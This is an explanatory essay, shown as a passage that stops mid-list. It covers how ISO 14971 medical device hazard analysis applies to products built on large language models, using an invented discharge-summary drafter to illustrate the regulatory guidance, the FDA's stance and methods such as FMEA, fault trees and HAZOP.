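# Applying Medical Device Hazard Analysis Standards to Large Language Models

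## How medical device risk management works

Medical device risk management is the work a manufacturer does to find out how its product could hurt someone, make that less likely or less serious, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The usual procedure comes from ISO 14971, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), covers every kind of device from dialysis machines to diagnostic software, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. Companies are now building medical software on large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to any written input. An LLM is very different from a dialysis machine, and whether the procedure still works for it depends on the details of each step.

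### A process instead of a list of safe designs

In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, Jos van Vroonhoven traces ISO 14971 to the European device directives of the 1990s. These required manufacturers to analyse the risks of their products but gave little guidance on what to do next or how much remaining risk was acceptable. Committees of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, formed a joint working group to fill the gap, and the first full edition came out in 2000. Van Vroonhoven, who works for Philips, convened the group when it prepared the 2019 edition.

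ISO 14971 sets out what a manufacturer has to do and write down for any medical device. Many other standards give specific technical solutions for specific risks, but ISO 14971 contains no maximum voltage, minimum accuracy or approved materials. An annex on the standard's reasoning gives two reasons for this approach. Manufacturers, regulators and health care providers had all accepted that "absolute safety" was out of reach, and devices had become too varied for product standards to cover all their risks.

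ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the level. The standards committee thought a universal level would be meaningless across so many devices, and that local laws, customs and values were a better guide. Management must base the criteria on the relevant regulations and international standards, and take account of the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. Still, two companies could both follow the standard and one could release a product that the other would scrap. Assessors check compliance by inspecting documents, so they can catch a missing analysis much more easily than a poor one.

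Use of ISO 14971 is formally voluntary. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of recognised standards to help manufacturers who "elect to declare conformity" with a standard to meet certain requirements (FDA, 2023). It added the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 in the same month that ISO published it (Mezher, 2020). In practice, the FDA relies on the standard more than the word "voluntary" suggests. When the agency declined to recognise the risk estimation method in a 2025 standard on biological safety, NAMSA's *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025* advised manufacturers to support their conclusions with evidence that fits ISO 14971.

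The European Union has harmonised the standard with both of its device regulations, as the Johner Institute notes, so the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers. Hovestadt's *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence* describes the fit between standard and law as less precise in other jurisdictions.

### Hazard, hazardous situation and harm

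ISO 14971 gives a few words narrower meanings than they have in everyday English. Harm covers any injury to people or worsening of their health, as well as damage to property or the environment. The working group meant this broadly, so the distress of someone who receives a false positive diagnosis counts. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", such as high voltage, bacteria or a wrong number on a screen. A hazard can lead to harm only through a hazardous situation, which is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards.

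One ISO example is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. The hazard is that the device gives no output. Its battery reaches the end of its life, and the patient's next check-up is too late to catch this. The hazardous situation is that the defibrillator cannot deliver a shock when the dangerous rhythm starts, and the harm is death.

In this vocabulary, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability of harm can be split into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Multiplying the two gives the probability of harm. The split is optional, but it is useful because P1 and P2 often depend on different people and different evidence. For the defibrillator, P1 depends on the battery and the clinic's schedule, while P2 depends on things like how fast an ambulance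 arrives. Safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a safe device is one whose risks someone has judged acceptable.

A hazard is different from a failure, and the distinction matters a great deal for language models. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for hazards in both normal and fault conditions, because a device can work as designed and still injure someone, and a search limited to failures would miss those injuries. Van Vroonhoven mentions reddened skin after radiation therapy and blood in the urine after a machine breaks up kidney stones, both of which can occur without any malfunction. A device can also fail without endangering anyone, as when a monitor in a storeroom won't switch on.

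### The steps in order

Risk management starts with a plan. Top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the plan turns that policy into criteria for the particular device. These must include criteria for cases where nobody can estimate the probability of harm. The plan also assigns responsibilities and describes how the team will verify its safety measures and gather information once the device is on sale. The team writes the plan early because it would be badly placed to decide which risks are acceptable after spending years on the device.

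The manufacturer then documents the device's intended use, which covers the medical purpose, the patients, the users, the setting and the way the device works. It also documents reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Pressing the wrong button counts as foreseeable misuse, and deliberate use for an unapproved purpose can too. Sabotage is usually excluded, although van Vroonhoven points out that manufacturers can foresee hacking, which is a form of sabotage.

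Building on that description, the team notes the characteristics of the device that affect safety, such as its accuracy or its need for calibration, and lists the known and foreseeable hazards. For each hazard, it works out which sequences of events could produce a hazardous situation. One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and each of those to several harms. Van Vroonhoven warns against assessing them as a single risk. ISO recommends starting from experience with similar devices. Working backwards from the harms is a useful shortcut, but the working group cautioned that it is not a thorough analysis. If a hazard is missing from the list, the team will not estimate its risk, control it or test for it in later steps.

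To estimate risk, the manufacturer assigns a probability and a severity to the harm that each hazardous situation could cause, either in numbers or in categories such as "remote" and "critical". The evidence can come from incident reports on similar devices, tests with typical users, clinical data or expert opinion. If the probability cannot be estimated, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and uses that list in later steps instead. A milder harm that happens often can be a larger risk than the worst outcome, so the manufacturer should not consider the worst outcome alone.

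Risk evaluation compares each estimate with the criteria in the plan. A risk that meets them needs no further reduction and becomes a residual risk, the standard's term for whatever risk remains. For any other risk, control is mandatory, and the options come in a fixed order of priority:

1. Design the hazard out, for example by making it impossible to touch the live parts of an electrical device.
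2. Add protective measures, such as an alarm or a lead screen.
3. Give users warnings, instructions and training.

Warnings come last for a good reason: they work only if people read them and act on them.

The manufacturer must verify both that each control is in the product and that it reduces the risk. A warning can appear on every screen without changing what users do. According to ISO, testing the dose accuracy of a drug injector can verify that the controls for safe dosing are effective. The manufacturer also has to check whether a control has created new risks, as when an alarm sounds so often that nurses start to ignore it. If a risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. Without such evidence, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.

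Several small risks can add up to a large one, even if each is acceptable on its own. The manufacturer therefore weighs the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks taken together, against the benefits of the device. The criteria for this judgment may differ from those for individual risks. If the overall residual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain. Before release, a final review confirms that the team has carried out the risk management plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that there is a system for collecting information afterwards. The risk management report records the result.

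Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer must collect information from users, installers, suppliers and published sources rather than wait for complaints. An unexpected hazard or a risk that has become unacceptable will reopen the analysis. A new and better alternative may also reopen it, because it changes what counts as the state of the art. Any of these can lead to action on devices that hospitals have already bought.

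The records from all these steps make up the risk management file. The file can take any form, and much of it may be pointers to documents kept elsewhere, but it has to provide traceability. An auditor should be able to start from any hazard on the list and find its analysis, its evaluation, its controls with evidence that they exist and work, and the judgment on the residual risk.

### What a large language model is

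An LLM learns statistical relations between words and fragments of words from a very large body of text. Given some text, it repeatedly adds a likely next fragment until the answer is complete. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, but they don't program it with a rule for each drug or disease. Because language is so general, one model can summarise a medical record, translate a leaflet and answer a question about chest pain. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, points out that the training data are often so vast that developers cannot know everything in them.

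Free-text input matters for risk management because a user can type anything, including combinations of facts that never came up during development. The model can also perform many tasks, which the FDA expects will make the bounds of a device's intended use hard to confirm. Most systems choose each fragment of output partly at random, so the same record can yield a good summary one time and a faulty one the next. The company that sells the medical product often relies on a foundation model, a general model that usually comes from another company, which may update it at any time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA says in its August 2026 discussion paper that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and the agency has asked for ideas on how manufacturers can detect and respond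 to such updates. The machine learning guidance that ISO (2026) published in June excludes LLMs, so it gives manufacturers little help here.

### The discharge-summary drafter

The example here is an invented product, the discharge-summary drafter. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of what was wrong, what the hospital did and which drugs the patient should keep taking. The family doctor relies on this summary. The drafter is an LLM that reads the hospital record and writes a first version, which a hospital doctor checks, corrects and signs. It drafts 100,000 summaries a year, and its manufacturer built it on another company's foundation model.

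Whether such a product is a medical device depends on the country. In the United States it probably isn't. Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device if it passes four tests in the FDA's guidance (transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that pass. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that regulators around the world are still working out whether and how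 to regulate documentation tools. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

This example assumes that the drafter is a regulated device. The assumption is reasonable because ISO 14971 expressly allows manufacturers to apply its process to products that only some countries class as devices, and a missing drug is equally dangerous whether or not the drafter is classed as one.

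The following example traces one hazard to the harm it causes. A patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart, and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting, to prevent a stroke. The drug is in the hospital record, but the drafter leaves it out of a fluent and otherwise accurate summary. The hospital doctor reads the draft, finds no errors in what it includes, and signs it. The family doctor works from the signed summary and does not continue the drug. Some weeks later the patient has a stroke. The case closely resembles one of ISO's examples, in which a user fails to notice a measurement error.

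| | Wrong measurement (ISO) | Missing anticoagulant (the drafter) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Incorrect information | A summary without the drug |
| Sequence of events | The device measures wrongly; the user does not notice | The model omits the drug; the hospital doctor does not notice |
| Hazardous situation | A clinician receives the wrong result, and the patient gets a wrong diagnosis or lacks proper treatment | The hospital doctor signs the summary, and it goes to the family doctor |
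| Harm | The disease progresses, or the patient suffers serious injury | The patient has a stroke |

Here P1 is the probability that a signed summary leaves the hospital without the drug, which happens only if the model omits it and the doctor misses the omission. P2 is the probability that the family doctor then does not continue the drug and the patient has a stroke that it would have prevented. ISO lets the manufacturer choose where to draw the line between P1 and P2, noting that an uncovered high-voltage terminal may be the hazardous situation in one analysis and a person touching it in another. The drafter's manufacturer could decide that the hazardous situation begins only when the patient stops taking the drug. That would move the family doctor's failure to continue the drug from P2 to P1 without changing P1 × P2.

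No component broke in this story. The software ran normally and the model returned a well-formed document, so that day's error log would contain nothing unusual.

The manufacturer could design the hazard out by having ordinary software copy the medication list from the record, so that the model never writes that part. A weaker option is a program that compares the draft with the record and flags any missing drug. An on-screen reminder for doctors to check the medicines is weaker still. Whichever control the team chooses, it would confirm that the control is in the released version and then that fewer signed summaries lack a drug. After release, the team would collect reports from hospitals and family doctors. It would also have to identify and record any new hazards the control creates. For instance, copying the list word for word would restore any drug that the hospital had stopped on purpose.

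## What device guidance says about large language models

Because ISO 14971 covers every kind of device, committees write companion documents on how particular technologies tend to fail. They have issued three since 2022 on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. The newest, ISO/TS 24971-2, excludes devices that use LLMs or other generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or similar content. The manufacturer of the discharge-summary drafter can follow ISO 14971, but none of the three companion documents covers LLMs.

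### From an American report to an international specification

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US nonprofit that develops standards for health technology, published the first document, the consensus report CR34971, in 2022. A small task force wrote it after searching the literature for machine learning failures in several industries. Pat Baird, who co-chaired AAMI's AI committee, told TechNation that the risk management process stayed the same and that the report added "a few new ways that this particular technology can fail". It covers five topics:

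- data management
- bias
- the storage, security and privacy of data
- overtrust, where people rely on a device more than they should
- adaptive systems, which go on changing after release

The task force also found that many projects had failed because the developers had plenty of data but did not understand how people would use the product, so the report has an annex on the team's qualifications. Overtrust is the topic most relevant to the drafter, since the doctor in the earlier example trusted a fluent summary.

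The FDA recognised the report, and according to AAMI (2023) no earlier guidance on AI had received that level of recognition. In 2023 AAMI and the British Standards Institution reissued it jointly, as the technical information report TIR34971 in the United States and as a British Standard in the United Kingdom. The new designations carried more weight, but the text was essentially the same as in 2022, apart from spelling and formatting. RAPS's *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices* describes a draft in which an international forum of device regulators recommended TIR34971 to manufacturers alongside ISO 14971.

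In *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024), Baird said generative AI "really wasn't around so much" when the group wrote TIR34971, and that the group was debating whether to add it. By then, a working group under van Vroonhoven was drafting an international version based mainly on TIR34971. Baird, also of Philips, was a member of that working group.

### What the 2026 text adds

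ISO/TS 24971-2 goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and adds advice for machine learning. The working group wrote in the introduction to its drafts that this guidance does not expand the standard's requirements. The second draft, CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), has no specific guidance on management's responsibilities, the risk management file or deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and refers readers to the general companion guide, ISO/TR 24971.

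Most of the additions help manufacturers find hazards. The certification and advisory organisation NSF, in its July 2026 review *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion*, picked out a 15-row table as the most useful part. Each row traces a hazard through a sequence of events and a hazardous situation to a harm, then lists suggested controls. The rows cover problems such as poor data, bias, overtrust and overfitting, which happens when a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new patients. Another annex lists questions about the device, which the working group did not intend as a checklist.

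A third annex grades autonomy on six levels, from level 0, where the device only supports manual work, to level 5, where it acts fully on its own and keeps learning. More autonomy can mean users notice less and have less chance to step in.

The text also separates three ways of changing a model after release. Retraining recalculates the model's parameters, the numbers it learned from data, and calls for new test data not used in training. Concept improvement revisits the model's design and acceptance criteria and repeats most of the development work. With continuous learning, the model updates itself as patient data arrive. A manufacturer that expects to retrain for safety reasons should decide in advance what will trigger retraining, and may need a way to restore the previous version.

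Two changes in the second draft matter for a product like the drafter. The working group added a warning that a device can fail "silently", without any signal to the user, as when an anticoagulant is missing, and asked manufacturers to count such failures in the overall residual risk. The group also changed one "should" to "shall", so that if a manufacturer considers performance monitoring necessary for safety, its plan "shall include" the methods and the data it will collect. This comes close to a new duty, although ISO 14971 already requires the plan to cover the collection of information after release.

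NSF mainly criticizes the content for naming the problems without giving ways to measure them. The text mentions sample sizes, the reliability of human labels and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance but develops none of them, so manufacturers still have to get their numbers elsewhere.

### When the exclusion entered

| Version | Date | Treatment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Ballot from 28 August to 20 November 2025 | Introduction names it as one AI technology; no exclusion |
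| Second draft | Ballot from 26 February to 21 May 2026 | Introduction still names it; scope excludes it |
| Published text | June 2026 | Scope excludes it |

The first draft, ISO's *Medical devices*, applied to any device that uses machine learning. The second draft added a sentence to its scope, under which the guidance "does not apply" to devices employing LLMs or generative AI. The exclusion came between the two ballots, probably while the working group was handling comments on the first draft. The European standards body CEN processed the second draft in parallel with ISO, so European manufacturers voted on the same exclusion through their national bodies.

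The committee appears to have given no public reason. ISO (2026) repeats the exclusion in the abstract published with the final text but does not explain it. Lack of time is one plausible explanation. In late 2024 Schmitt expected publication during 2025, and van Vroonhoven told him that a ballot on a draft international standard takes 12 weeks, with several rounds of comments to work through. New material on LLMs could have meant another round. Baird raised a different concern in the same interview, saying he went back and forth on whether an incomplete list of hazards was better than no list.

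The advice may also have been a poor fit. NSF notes that the text assumes models with a limited range of outputs, a correct answer to compare them with, and inputs that do not vary much. The drafter has none of these. One bias check in the second draft is to submit a patient's record, change the age or gender, resubmit it and compare the two diagnoses. If the drafter's team tried this, they would get two differently worded summaries, but that could happen with an unchanged record too. To attribute a difference to the change in age or gender, they would need many summaries of each version and a way to score them.

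### An LLM that only sorts

The exclusion is clear enough for the drafter but much less clear for a product that uses an LLM and gives only a few possible answers. Suppose a hospital wants software that marks each referral letter "urgent" or "routine", and the developer uses an LLM whose answers the software restricts to those two words.

The ISO text defines a machine learning model as something that "generates predictions based on input data" and results from training. An LLM fits this definition because each fragment of text it adds is a prediction. A scope clause can leave out part of what the definitions cover, so NSF goes too far in concluding that the exclusion, read strictly, contradicts the text's own definitions. The problem is that the drafts define twelve terms, including "underfitting", but not "large language model" or "generative AI".

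Read literally, the guidance excludes the letter sorter because it is a device "employing" an LLM. It would cover a small classifier that the developer trained from scratch on the same letters. Yet the main hazard for both is marking a letter about a possible cancer "routine", and the obvious test for both is to compare their labels with those of experienced doctors. This is a good argument for drawing the line by task. The FDA has described classification, outlining structures in images, and predicting risk as work that developers gave to non-generative models.

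But the two products differ in what the developer knows. The ISO text's highest-ranked controls include checking that the training data are complete, correct and separate from the test data. A developer who rents another company's foundation model usually can't check any of this. It also can't decide when the supplier retrains the model, so it can't follow much of the advice on retraining.

The sensible course for such a developer is to borrow the hazard table and the testing advice, record which recommended controls are impossible and why, and avoid claiming that the guidance covers the device. The label makes little formal difference, because ISO 14971 applies in full either way. NSF expects manufacturers to decide for themselves where the label applies and to justify the decision in their risk files. NSF gives image denoisers as another awkward case. Some are literally generative, because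 they use generative networks to produce a cleaner scan, but engineers can check the result against a better scan of the same patient.

### What the FDA has authorised

The number of generative devices in the United States is similarly uncertain. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Yet in June 2026 the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software to use "patient-facing" LLMs. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* dates the clearance to 23 December 2025.

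UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjustment. Patients report their readings by voice or text, and the app replies with instructions. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

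That design probably explains the count of zero. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app does not contain the words "large language model" or "generative". The agency describes a "conversation service" and a separate "clinical service", and places the app in class II, the middle of the three US risk classes, as equivalent to an insulin dosing system already on the market. The company may make certain later changes without a new application, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic, always giving the same dose for the same inputs. In the ISO wording, though, the app is a device employing an LLM, so the 2026 guidance would not apply.

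Keeping the model out of the dose calculation removes the worst hazard but leaves smaller ones. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the conversation service records 150, the algorithm will calculate a dose from the wrong number. The FDA's summary mentions usability studies, software testing and a risk analysis, but reports no separate test of how accurately the conversation service records what patients say.

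MedTech Dive reports that a handful of other generative products have breakthrough designation, which is not an authorisation. They include tools from Aidoc and from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report. A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

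### The status of the FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published the discussion paper on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The paper contains 26 questions and outlines possible approaches, including a two-axis way of grading risk and an evaluation loosely modelled on how doctors qualify.

Manufacturers can't yet rely on any of the ideas in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not set out what evidence the FDA will expect in applications. The agency also left open whether the ideas fall within its existing legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the suggestions for design and premarket testing fit existing processes, while those for monitoring after release may need new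 authority.

Covington estimates that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA took the same route with AI devices in general, publishing a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years after that. In the meantime it made policy case by case. For example, it approved the first plans for pre-agreed software changes as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. Covington also points out that the new paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices, which matters to companies selling tools that draft discharge summaries.

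Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. But Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many developers are keeping to administrative tools and other products that aren't regulated as devices until the FDA clarifies its expectations.

Lenz's sharpest criticism is that the FDA paper doesn't discuss how to write design inputs for generative devices, even though the FDA acknowledges that their outputs vary. Design inputs are the written requirements a product has to meet, and under device rules a manufacturer derives its acceptance criteria from them. Lenz argues that the question of how to write them should come before any discussion of risk or testing. The drafter's manufacturer would have to define an acceptable summary for every kind of patient the hospital discharges, and neither the FDA paper nor the ISO guidance explains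 how.

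## Intended use and the identification of hazards

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer writes down the intended use before it looks for hazards. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), the British edition of the AAMI guide, keeps that order for machine learning. Each step depends on decisions made in the one before. The drafter's manufacturer can't judge how dangerous a missing blood test result is until it has decided whether family doctors will rely on the summary for test results, and it can't choose test patients until it knows whether the product covers children.

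An intended use for the drafter might read: "Drafts discharge summaries for adult inpatients from the electronic record, for review and signature by a hospital doctor." This excludes uses such as drafting summaries for children, writing letters to patients, and producing summaries that no doctor reviews. The manufacturer also has to analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse. On a busy ward some doctors will sign without reading, and a children's ward may borrow the product.

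### Reasoning backward

In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt read the EU Medical Device Regulation as requiring the same sequence, in which a company states a use, then estimates, controls and monitors the risks of that use. They call this "forward-walking" and argue that it breaks down for LLMs.

The paper's example is a tool that helps general practitioners spot lung cancer. The doctor uploads the patient's records and a chest X-ray and types a request. The stated use covers patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer and excludes emergency care. One doctor asks the model to examine the X-ray and report on suspected lung cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, a pocket of pus in the lung. The model answers both, and its answer to the second may also cover empyema, which is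 pus between the lung and the chest wall. According to the paper, the tool's use now extends to patients with any kind of lung disease, although the manufacturer never decided to extend it.

One of the three difficulties the paper identifies is that the intended use shifts with whatever users type, so it can't serve as a fixed starting point for identifying hazards.

Risk controls can create new hazards. For example, a model might invent symptoms that point to pneumonia and then wrongly diagnose empyema. If the company trains it further on human ratings of its answers, raters can penalise obviously false statements but may miss this error, because the link between pneumonia and empyema is medically sound. The only error is that this patient never had pneumonia. The extra training may therefore make the model better at lung disease in general while it continues to invent symptoms.

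The remaining difficulty is that after release the model may take on uses and patient groups that nobody tested.

*LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management* (Onitiu, 2025) proposes that companies identify a model's intended uses by working backward. The idea comes from computer science, where a program can start from a goal and work back through sub-goals to the facts that would support it. The company first explores what the model can do within one kind of task, such as answering questions, and then asks which intended uses follow. It works out which questions the model can handle and how users need to word them, and it records which risks each control reduces and for which tasks. It also plans live monitoring for errors such as fabrication, which no version of the model is likely to eliminate. The proposal would leave the regulation itself unchanged.

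A team developing a model to draft summaries of hospital stays would test it on many kinds of stay before writing the statement of intended use. The team might find that the model summarises routine surgery well but loses track of patients who moved between three wards. The team could then exclude those patients from the intended use or design a control for them.

### Narrowing the product

Besides controlling the model, the manufacturer designs the interface, can check the inputs and decides which tasks to permit. Onitiu and colleagues mention restricting the model to a set scope, but only as one of several useful techniques. This restriction deserves more weight, and it affects each of their three difficulties differently.

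In ISO terms, rewording a prompt doesn't change the intended use, because the manufacturer defines it. A doctor who goes beyond the intended use is engaged in foreseeable misuse, which the standard already covers. The manufacturer can also replace the text box with a button marked "assess for lung cancer", so that the doctor can't ask the model about an abscess, and a simple age check can turn away a patient aged 30. The problem in the example also comes partly from a loosely stated intended use. The tool offers differential diagnosis, which means weighing up the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, and an abscess is one of those diseases, so the second doctor was arguably within the intended use.

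Fixing the wording of prompts would remove a source of error. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (2026) tested an LLM on 80 fictional cases, each worded in three ways, as a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic specialist might. Two surgeons scored the 240 answers without knowing which framing had produced them. The model did well on non-urgent cases under all three framings. On urgent cases, the patient's framing led to the most safety-critical errors, mainly because the model failed to recognise the urgency. The study tested only one model and used fictional cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other products.

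But a fixed prompt determines only part of what the model reads. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026) describes a real counterpart to the drafter, built by Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The system uses template prompts and writes only two sections, the clinical summary and the plan with requested actions. Yet about 80% of the electronic record is free text, so the model still receives whatever the staff wrote, including abbreviations, contradictions and paragraphs pasted from an earlier admission.

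The point about risk controls holds for further training, whose side effects are hard to foresee, but it is much weaker for controls outside the model. Ordinary software that copies the medication list does the same thing every time, so the team can work out in advance how it might go wrong. ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to look for new risks from controls. The paper's example therefore supports preferring controls outside the model, but it is a poor reason to give up the forward order.

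The claim about new uses after release is the least convincing. An LLM adapts its answer to the text it is given, but its parameters stay the same unless someone retrains it. The paper conflates these two kinds of change. The problem can still arise, though, because the supplier may replace the foundation model, and hospital staff may discover that the drafter also writes passable referral letters.

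For a narrow product, the forward order from intended use to hazards still works, and exploring the model first is a sensible way to prepare for it. Onitiu and colleagues ask for little more than this, since they say their approach complements the existing one. Their approach also needs a boundary, because the question "What can this model do?" has no final answer. The company must first pick a kind of task to explore, and by picking one it has already begun to state an intended use.

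### A general chatbot asked for medical advice

Narrowing the intended use doesn't work as well for a general chatbot. A user might type that their chest feels tight after climbing the stairs and ask whether to worry. If the company offers the chatbot for writing, coding and general questions, with no stated medical purpose, it may never have begun a device risk analysis. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is looking more closely at generative AI as consumer tools like this one spread. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked that "device" not include functions outside the legal definition. That is a fair reading of the law, but it also means that a company's stated purpose can help determine whether anyone has to look for medical hazards.

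Asking a chatbot about chest pain is highly foreseeable in ISO 14971's sense, but the duty to analyse foreseeable misuse applies only to products already under the standard's risk management process.

The company could try to block medical questions, but no clear boundary separates them from other questions. People ask for recipes for a father who takes warfarin, for a training plan after a heart attack, or for help with an email telling the boss about a diagnosis. A filter strict enough to catch all of these would also block much ordinary use. Refusing can be dangerous too, if a person with chest pain gets no advice to call an ambulance. The chatbot's users are mostly lay people, who ask questions as patients, the framing that had the worst results in the shoulder and elbow study.

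For a general-purpose model, reasoning backward from actual use to intended use works better than starting with the intended use. The company would study what people ask and how well the model answers, then state which uses it is prepared to take responsibility for. However, Onitiu and colleagues limit their proposal to models developed or adapted for medical purposes, so it excludes general-purpose models, where it is needed most.

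### Four ways to look for hazards

After defining the intended use, the team has to identify the hazards. BSI notes that a manufacturer is more likely to miss hazards when there is little real-world experience with similar products, and the hazard table in ISO/TS 24971-2 does not cover LLMs.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025, one by a doctor and one by an LLM, without knowing which was which. They found the LLM's summaries about as correct and more concise, but less complete, and rejected nine of them (3.1%). In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) checked summaries of 100 emergency visits section by section for errors such as inaccuracy and fabrication.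 Based on this evidence, the drafter's team would put omission near the top of its list. But reviewers mostly find the kinds of error that researchers ask them to look for, so the team also needs a more systematic search.

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** starts with individual components. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as evaluating every component failure and predicting its effects. In hospitals, the components are often steps in a workflow. As *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025) explains, a team from several disciplines maps the process and tries to predict how each step could fail. The team then scores each failure for its likelihood, how easily it would be detected, and how severe the result would be if it went undetected.

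The drafter's map might have six steps:

1. Software fetches the patient's notes.
2. It selects those that fit into the model's input.
3. The model writes the draft.
4. The screen displays it.
5. The doctor corrects and signs it.
6. The system sends it to the family doctor.

FMEA is good at finding failures in the steps around the model. For example, the software might miss notes that one ward keeps in a separate system, or cut the oldest notes, including the list of drugs the patient was taking on arrival. It might also send the summary to a family doctor the patient left last year.

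Hazards are much harder to identify in the model's own step, because its basic failure mode is "writes the wrong text". *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an FMEA of a system that turns heart ultrasound results into reports for patients. The team predicted three failure modes: invented clinical implications, missed changes since the previous scan, and misread numbers. They then generated 60 reports and found one fabrication, in which the model wrongly inferred that a patient needed a pacemaker from an isolated abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction. They added explicit prohibitions to the prompt.

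This error belongs under "invented clinical implications", so the analysis did anticipate it in a sense. But that label would fit almost any false medical conclusion and gave no particular reason to test for pacemakers. FMEA also depends heavily on the experience of the people conducting it, as *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) notes.

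**Fault trees** work backward from a harm to its causes. The team starts with one harm, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, then asks the same of each answer. For the patient who has a stroke, the draft must lack the anticoagulant, the hospital doctor must miss the omission, and the family doctor must fail to continue the drug. An "and" joins these three events because the harm requires all of them. Below the first event, the tree lists several causes joined by "or": the software missed the note, cut it for length, or passed it to a model that left the drug out.

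The tree helps a team choose controls. Every path to the stroke includes the doctor missing the omission, so requiring the doctor to confirm each drug would guard against omissions from any cause. But the team may treat events joined by "and" as independent and multiply their probabilities, even though a fluent draft probably makes the doctor more likely to miss an omission. A fault tree also has to start from a harm, so a team cannot build one for a harm that nobody has thought of.

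**The hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** uses prompts to get past the team's habits of thought. The team takes one intended function and applies a set of guide words to it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives "more", "less" and "reverse" as examples of these words, which chemical engineers first used for things like flow and pressure in pipes. Here the function is that the draft lists the medicines the patient should take after discharge:

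| Guide word | Deviation in the draft | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| More | It includes a drug that the hospital stopped | The patient restarts a drug that caused bleeding |
| Less | It leaves out the anticoagulant | The patient has a stroke |
| Reverse | It says "stop" where the record says "continue" | The patient gives up a needed drug |
| Other than | It lists another patient's medicines | The patient takes the wrong drugs |

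The method suits a medication list because everyone agrees on what the list should contain. It is much less useful for the paragraph describing the hospital stay, because "less" could mean any missing fact and two good doctors would write different paragraphs from the same record.

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** treats accidents as failures of control. It begins with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system, and what feedback comes back. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe because:

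- nobody takes it
- someone takes it when it causes a hazard
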